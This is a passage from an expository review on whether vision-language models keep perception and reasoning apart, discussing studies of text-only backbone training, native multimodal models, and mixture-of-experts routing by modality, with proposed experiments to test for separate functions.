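Perception and reasoning can fail on the same graphs without being fused, because some graphs are harder for both. A graph with many lines takes longer to copy and is harder to colour, so if one person copied the graphs and another coloured the copies, they would tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose a quarter of the graphs are easy, and the model correctly describes 90 per cent of these and none of the hard ones. Given a correct description, it can colour 80 per cent of the easy graphs and 15 per cent of the hard ones. Overall, perception accuracy is then 22.5 per cent, reasoning accuracy about 31 per cent and end-to-end accuracy 18 per cent, even though the two stages fail independently within each group.

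Some errors in the description are also harmless. If the model leaves out the line between points A and B but gives them different colours anyway, its solution can still be correct, even though the description counts as a failure in perception accuracy. If 15 per cent of the 387 imperfect descriptions led to correct solutions, that would explain the entire excess of 59 solutions without any shared difficulty.

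That share is realistic. In the run that lowered perception accuracy to 2.2 per cent, end-to-end accuracy was still 13.2 per cent. The model described only 11 graphs exactly but solved 66, so at least 55 solutions followed an imperfect description. That is about 11 per cent of all imperfect descriptions. The errors in those descriptions may have been harmless, or the model may have relied on the picture rather than its description while it reasoned.

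Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing graphs with the same number of points and lines, and by counting the solutions that follow exact descriptions separately from those that follow inexact ones. They could also remove the picture once the model has written its description. But even a result of exactly 7 per cent would not prove the two-part view, because one set of weights could make unrelated mistakes in copying and colouring.

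### What a backbone learns from text alone

Reasoning may also improve more easily because the backbone has already learned much of it from text. To test this, Han, Tong and colleagues (*Learning to See Before Seeing*, 2025) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then turned each into a VLM in the same way. Most of the models had three billion weights and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text before any images.

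Increasing the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) improved the VLMs' visual abilities until that share reached about 75 per cent. Text that describes how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. Han and colleagues then repeated the reasoning experiment with three vision encoders. More reasoning text improved results on reasoning-heavy tests by a similar amount with each encoder, but its effect on perception tests varied between encoders.

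They also removed some of the picture-based instructions from the last stage of training. Removing those that exercise perception lowered performance more than removing those that exercise reasoning, mainly on general questions about pictures and on reading text and charts. They conclude that VLMs inherit visual reasoning mainly from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and on training with pictures. But the instruction collection had 1.8 million examples for perception and only 0.6 million for reasoning, so removing the perception set took away three times as many examples.

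Across 105 of the three-billion-weight models, scores on the two more perceptual groups of tests correlated with each other at 0.37, and scores on the two groups that need more reasoning correlated at 0.33. Correlations between the perceptual and reasoning groups were close to zero or slightly negative. Han and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two loosely connected abilities, and note that the model-merging experiments on LLaVA-NeXT suggested the same. However, many of these small models scored poorly. A typical one got about 26 per cent on the knowledge tests, many of which offer four options, so that guessing would get 25 per cent. Guessing weakens correlations between tests.

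A larger experiment fits their account less well. They trained two models with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens each, one with a mixture that favours language and the other with more reasoning text and less description of the visual world. The second model did better overall, but it gained more on the two perceptual groups (2.7 points on general questions about pictures and 2.1 on reading text and charts) than on the two groups that need more reasoning (0.7 and 0.3).

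Training on text also affected how well models recognised kinds of object. Han and colleagues asked models which of four objects or scenes appeared in a picture, and the backbone trained on ordinary web pages did best. Its advantage was clearest when the object was small or medium-sized. Web pages mention a wide range of things, so this backbone may have learned more about the objects in the options. Part of the ability therefore came from training on text alone, even though the test was designed to need little reasoning.

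### The same backbone before and after visual training

If visual training merged perception with the backbone's knowledge of language, it might also change how the model handles text alone. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) compared the VLMs Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral with the text-only models they came from, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo.

The model had to count rectangles and trapeziums, either from a picture or from the code that draws it. The code listed the lines of all the shapes in random order, so the model had to work out which lines belonged together and what angles they made. This would have been much easier if it could form something like an image.

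Both VLMs did well with the picture and poorly with the code. On the code, they did about as well as the text-only models, whether or not the researchers gave them examples and let them reason in writing first. Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict the number of shapes from the models' internal vectors for the code. The probes did better than chance, but no better on the VLMs than on the text-only models.

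They also tested whether a simple mapping could match a text's vectors to a vision encoder's vectors for the corresponding picture. Visual training did not make this easier for the code or for captions of COCO photographs. The captions are closer to our test case because they name everyday objects. Learning from photographs of birds may therefore do little to make a VLM's representation of the written word "bird" more like an image.

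The result suggests that visual training adds a way to process pictures and leaves text processing largely unchanged. Earlier circuit experiments also found that VLMs normally use different components for pictures and text, though some of these components could replace each other. But the models Singh and colleagues studied may have components shared between pictures and text that the shape task doesn't engage, and the task measures transfer only from pictures to text.

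Different training can produce some transfer. Singh and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-VL-7B without its vision encoder. They gave the original model a picture and the copy the matching code, and trained the copy to reproduce the original's internal vectors at the position where the answer begins. The copy never saw a question or a correct count in training. It usually counted shapes from code better than both Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, even in drawings with more shapes than it had trained on, and its general language abilities hardly changed. The gains were modest when the prompt included solved examples. Still, the original VLM's lack of transfer was evidently not due to a fixed barrier between its visual and textual processing.

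### Separate improvement and separate parts

Two abilities can improve at different rates even if they use the same components. If a network gets forty examples of colouring for every example of copying, it will probably learn to colour first, whichever parts of the network the two abilities depend on. Separate parts can also improve together if both get enough training. The experiments by Wu and colleagues therefore explain why reasoning improves more than perception, but they don't show which parts of the network either ability depends on.

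The format of the answers can make the model look more divided than it is. The output is split into a description and a solution, but the backbone uses the same layers and weights to write both. Writing the description may take some reasoning, because the model has to put the image's content into a particular notation. While the model writes the solution, its attention layers can still draw on the visual tokens. The robot-scene system, by contrast, was divided, because its text-only language model received only written descriptions of the picture.

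Researchers could use these puzzles to look for a division in the network by training two copies of one model. The first copy would learn only to describe the pictures, and the second only to solve puzzles from correct descriptions, without the pictures. If adding both sets of weight changes to the original model produced both improvements in full, the two kinds of training would not have interfered with each other. The researchers would then have to ablate the components that changed most in each copy to find out whether either ability could fail without the other failing too.

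Copying graphs and grids also doesn't require recognizing any kinds of objects beyond lines and digits. A version for our test case could show several birds and ask which could live on fish alone. To measure reasoning, the researchers could supply the correct description, a list of the species. They would have to decide whether writing "bird" instead of "heron" counts as a perceptual error, since only some questions require knowing the species.

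## Models trained on images and text together

Fine-tuning usually starts with an encoder that can already recognise objects and a backbone that can already answer written questions. If the finished model keeps perception and reasoning apart, that may be only because engineers built it from two networks. But if models that learn from images and text together develop a similar division, without a pretrained encoder or earlier training on text alone, training itself must favour it. Joint training does not make a model process images and text alike, since even Gemma 3 used almost entirely different components at image and text positions.

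### What a "native" model inherits

Developers call models "native" even when they were trained in quite different ways. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for models that learn from all their kinds of input from the start, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. Their definition allows an encoder that starts untrained and learns along with the rest of the model, a design they call late fusion. In early fusion, a single transformer receives both image patches and words, and only a linear map turns each patch into a vector.

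Many models that their makers call native do not meet this definition. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has a vision encoder. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model with 68.5 billion weights that turns images into discrete codes and predicts the next code as it would predict the next word. To produce the codes, the system finds the entry in a fixed list closest to a vision encoder's vector, then encodes the difference between the two with another list, and so on. But the encoder is already aligned with language, and the backbone is built on an existing language model, LongCat-Flash-Lite.

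In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained a backbone from scratch on text, video and captioned images, but their main models still pass images through a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder.

| Model | Vision encoder at the start | Backbone at the start |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Next | Aligned with language | Existing language model |
| Main models of Tong and colleagues | Pretrained and frozen | Untrained |
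| Late fusion, Shukor and colleagues | Untrained | Untrained |
| Early fusion, Shukor and colleagues | None | Untrained |

Gemma 4 12B is a current model without an encoder, but most of what researchers know about such designs comes from smaller experimental models. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found that designs without an encoder (early fusion) and with one (late fusion) improved at almost the same rate as training computation increased. They then fine-tuned two models of about 1.5 billion weights on LLaVA's instructions. On five tests of questions about pictures, the model with an encoder averaged 46.8 per cent and the one without averaged 47.6 per cent.

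Good performance therefore does not require a separate perceptual network, at least at this size and with images only 224 pixels wide. But the early-fusion model may have developed its own perceptual stage, like the implicit encoder that *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* proposes for Gemma 4 12B. Test scores cannot show whether it did.

### How a mixture of experts makes specialisation countable

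In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers use this design because it lets a model hold more weights without more computation per token. It also lets researchers track which experts process image patches and which process words.

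For a token with vector h, the router multiplies h by a matrix W and turns the results into one probability per expert:

p = softmax(Wh)

The layer runs only the K experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by the rescaled probabilities. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts and K is 8. A patch showing the heron's bill might go to one set of eight and the word "fish" to another. Training determines this routing, not an engineer. All tokens still share the attention layers, which are not divided into experts.

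Shukor and colleagues examined an early-fusion model that sent each token to one of eight experts in each layer. The experts were most specialised by modality (image or text) in the first layers. Specialisation then declined with depth and rose again in the last layers. The model had no pretrained encoder or backbone, so this separation can't have come from joining separately trained parts.

Either of two simple differences could lead a router to separate image tokens from text tokens, whatever the experts then do with them. In the first layer, an image patch is little more than a list of colour values, so its vector probably looks nothing like a word's. In the last layers, the model has to predict the next word at text positions but has nothing to predict at image positions.

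### Text, vision and mixed experts

Tong and colleagues looked for specialisation in a larger model, which has 13.5 billion weights and uses 1.5 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 256 experts and sends each token to 16 of them. They trained the model to predict words and generate images, using a trillion tokens, half of them text.

After training, they measured the rates R_text and R_image at which text and image tokens reached each expert, and computed

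S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image).

An expert counts as a text expert if S is above 0.5, which means it receives text tokens at more than three times the rate of image tokens. It counts as a vision expert if S is below −0.5, and as multimodal if S is in between. For example, if an expert receives 12 per cent of text tokens and 3 per cent of image tokens, S is (12 − 3)/(12 + 3), or 0.6, so it is a text expert.

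Most experts specialised in text, although training penalised uneven use of them. Text experts dominated the early layers, and vision and multimodal experts became more common in later ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model first processes images and text separately and then integrates them. They say the design imposes no human assumptions about how to divide the experts, but it included a modality-specific expert, so a little of the separation was built in.

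Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, studied publicly available trained models. They ran 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens through Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and calculated what share of each expert's tokens were text. If experts had no preference, most of the shares would be near 50 per cent. Instead, the distribution had two peaks, with 462 experts at 0 to 5 per cent text and 433 at 60 to 65 per cent. The model has more than 5,500 experts, so these two ranges contain fewer than a sixth of them.

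Experts in the lower peak process almost only images, but those in the upper peak still get more than a third of their tokens from images. Gemma 4 26B-A4B also had two peaks, but most experts in Kimi-VL-A3B did not specialize strongly in either images or text. Marsili and colleagues suggest that this may be because Kimi-VL has only 64 experts per layer, half as many as the other two models.

### Why the accounts of depth disagree

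Two further studies differ on where in the network images and text separate. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, also examined Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. To find visual experts, they rendered written instructions as images and compared how often each expert was active for the text and image versions. Bo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, compared the vectors of visual and text tokens in both LLaVA-1.5, which has no experts, and a VLM built on DeepSeekMoE, which has them.

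| Study | Model | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Early fusion, from scratch | Separation strongest in the first layers, weaker in the middle, rising at the end |
| Tong and colleagues | New backbone with SigLIP 2 | Mostly text experts early, more vision and mixed experts later |
| Marsili and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Strong preferences across the layers |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Visual experts in early and last layers |
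| Bo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and a DeepSeekMoE model | Varies by model and layer, with no clear boundary |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models. Tong and colleagues trained probes to identify the kind of object in ImageNet photographs. The probes' accuracy rose from 12.8 per cent at SigLIP 2's first layer to 86.3 per cent at its last, and stayed at or slightly above that level throughout the backbone. The early backbone layers therefore had little recognition left to do, which may be why they contained few vision experts. The early-fusion model's first layers had to start from colour values. The late layers differ too, because Tong and colleagues' model also has to output images, so vision experts are useful near the end.

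Differences in how the papers measure specialisation explain more of the disagreement. Marsili and colleagues sampled equal numbers of patches and text tokens, so an expert's text share s can be converted into the score of Tong and colleagues, S = 2s − 1. Bo and colleagues' specialisation index is the average absolute value of S over all experts and layers. Shukor and colleagues use 1 − H(s), where H is the binary entropy, which measures how evenly an expert's tokens are split between images and text. The table applies each measure to three possible experts.

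| Text share of the expert's tokens | S, and its label | Contribution to the index of Bo and colleagues | 1 − H(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −0.95, vision | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 62.5% | 0.25, multimodal | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.60, text | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Marsili and colleagues call the 433 experts in Qwen3-VL's upper peak text-leaning, but Tong and colleagues would count them all as multimodal. By the entropy measure, they would hardly count as specialised.

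Xu and colleagues and Marsili and colleagues studied the same model, so the difference between their results must come from their methods. Xu and colleagues count an expert as visual only if the share of image tokens on which it is active is at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of text tokens. That threshold is demanding, because the average expert is active on only 8/128, or about 6 per cent, of the tokens. An expert that is active on 10 per cent of image tokens and 0.3 per cent of text tokens has a text share of 3 per cent, which puts it in Marsili and colleagues' lower peak, but it does not meet Xu and colleagues' threshold. The two studies also used different images. Xu and colleagues used pictures of text, while Marsili and colleagues included flowers, medical images and diagrams.

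Bo and colleagues' finding is compatible with specialised experts, because a router can separate two groups of vectors along one direction even if they overlap in most other respects. They did not count experts in this comparison. They also report that, within a single layer, some tokens remain typical of their modality and others do not. Part of that variation is unrelated to perception, because their visual tokens fell roughly into two clusters, one for the content of the picture and one for the blank padding around it.

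### An image expert is not necessarily a perceiver

All these measures record what kind of token an expert receives, but not what the expert does with it. If one layer sends every patch of the heron photograph to expert A and every word of "Does this bird eat fish?" to expert B, both experts are perfectly specialised by modality.

Expert A might sharpen the outline of the bill, which is perception. It might also add "eats fish" to the visual tokens because training has linked such bills with fishing, which is closer to inference. Expert B processes the word "bird", but by this layer attention may have brought visual information to that position. Expert B could then determine whether the bird is a heron or a stork. In that case, both experts do some perceiving and some reasoning, although they never process the same kind of token.

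An expert can also process both images and text but have a single function. For example, an expert that receives both image patches of herons and the word "heron" counts as multimodal, but it might only recall what herons eat.

Tong and colleagues' results suggest that routing depends more on the input than on the task. They compared which experts processed image tokens when the model described pictures and when it generated them, and found a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. Describing and generating pictures are quite different tasks, although neither is a clear case of reasoning.

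Shukor and colleagues found that assigning one feed-forward network to images and another to text worked worse than using a learned router. This suggests that the useful division is not simply between images and text. However, their learned version had eight experts per layer, so extra capacity may account for some of its advantage. In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking in models that produce vectors for search, but there the learned router and its experts also had the advantage of pretraining.

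### Experts that respond to kinds of object

Experts that process images also differ in which images they process. Marsili and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs of each of 200 kinds of object. For each kind, they listed the experts that were active on several patches in at least 60 per cent of the photographs, then measured how much the lists for different kinds overlapped. Kinds with related meanings tended to share more experts. The correlation between distance in meaning and overlap was −0.38, so meaning accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in overlap.

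They conclude that the experts specialise by meaning and not by appearance, citing pairs such as jellyfish and sea slugs, or tabby cats and golden retrievers. The animals in each pair look different, but two sea creatures or two furry pets also look alike in many ways. A stronger test would be whether a heron chick shares more experts with adult herons than a plastic decoy does.

The router chooses an expert for each token from the token's vector, before the expert processes it. If patches of herons reliably go to certain experts, whatever distinguishes those patches must therefore already be in their vectors, from the encoder or from earlier layers. Routing by kind would be evidence that recognition has at least begun by that layer. It would not show that the experts recognise herons, and we could infer little from it about what they contribute.

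### Strengthening the experts for mathematics

Xu and colleagues came closer to testing function by giving Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B the same mathematics problems as text and as clear pictures of that text. It solved 92.8 per cent of the text problems and 87.4 to 89.0 per cent of the pictured ones, depending on how visually complex the pictures were. For problems it solved only as text, 68 to 73 per cent of its mistakes with the pictures were in the reasoning rather than in reading the problem.

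To find mathematics experts, Xu and colleagues compared how often each expert was active on written school mathematics and on general instructions. These experts were mostly in the middle layers and overlapped very little with the visual experts. Pictures also changed the routing in those layers, more so in the versions on which the model scored lower. They suspect that pictures cause the router to underuse the experts needed for reasoning.

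They tested this by raising the router's raw score r for each expert they had identified:

r′ = r + λσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the experts' scores in that layer, and λ was 0.5 for this model. If σ is 2, an expert's score of 1 rises to 2. This makes the router more likely to choose that expert but doesn't force it to. Accuracy on one set of pictured problems rose from 88.2 to 89.4 per cent, closing about a quarter of the gap with text. Across six tests that also included physics, chemistry and diagrams, with experts chosen to suit each test, the average rose from 59.2 to 60.7. Raising the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered the average to 56.3.

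The random control shows that the choice of experts matters. It would help to know whether the same change also improves answers to written problems. If it did, these experts might simply be useful for mathematics, whether or not pictures had disrupted the routing.

It would be premature to call these experts a reasoning part. Xu and colleagues found that experts identified from arithmetic problems raised the score on a test with many geometry problems by only 0.3 points, while experts identified from text versions of that test raised it by 1.9. In Llama 4 Scout, the arithmetic experts lowered the score. The experts seem to be specific to a type of problem, and some may respond to numerals or symbols more than to reasoning.

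Marsili and colleagues' training experiments raise a similar doubt. They identified 2,768 mathematics experts in the same model by translating the router's weights into words, then trained only those experts. An equal number of randomly chosen experts from outside the set learned the mathematics tasks about as well. Experts linked to mathematics may matter when the finished model solves a problem, but other experts also seem able to learn mathematics.

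Xu and colleagues also did not test for a double dissociation. They strengthened the mathematics experts, but did not check whether the model could still name objects without them, or whether it could still do written mathematics without the visual experts. They identified the visual experts using pictures of text, so the same experts may not matter for recognizing herons or buses. They acknowledge that their results do not strictly establish the cause of the reasoning errors.

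### Testing a model that never had an encoder

No study seems to have tested whether recognising an object and reasoning about it can fail separately in an encoder-free model. The experiments that corrupted the image positions in Gemma 4 12B and Chameleon do not settle this, because a model could both recognise an object and reason about it at those positions.

A fair test has to vary the task while keeping the modality the same. Suppose a researcher removes the image experts from an early-fusion model, and the model can no longer tell whether two photographs show the same kind of bird but still answers the written question "Do herons eat fish?" This could happen because the experts handled perception and the rest of the model did the reasoning, or because the experts did all the processing of images, including any inference.

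The researcher could add a picture of the sentence "Do herons eat fish?" and ask the model first to copy the sentence and then to answer the question. This would test the model on an image without requiring it to recognise a bird. If the damaged model could do both tasks but still failed to match the photographs, the missing experts would be specific to seeing objects. If it could copy the sentence and answer the typed version of the question, but not the pictured one, those experts would have contributed to reasoning about what the model reads in pictures. If it could not copy the sentence, they would be needed for reading as well, and the experiment could not show whether they also contribute to reasoning.
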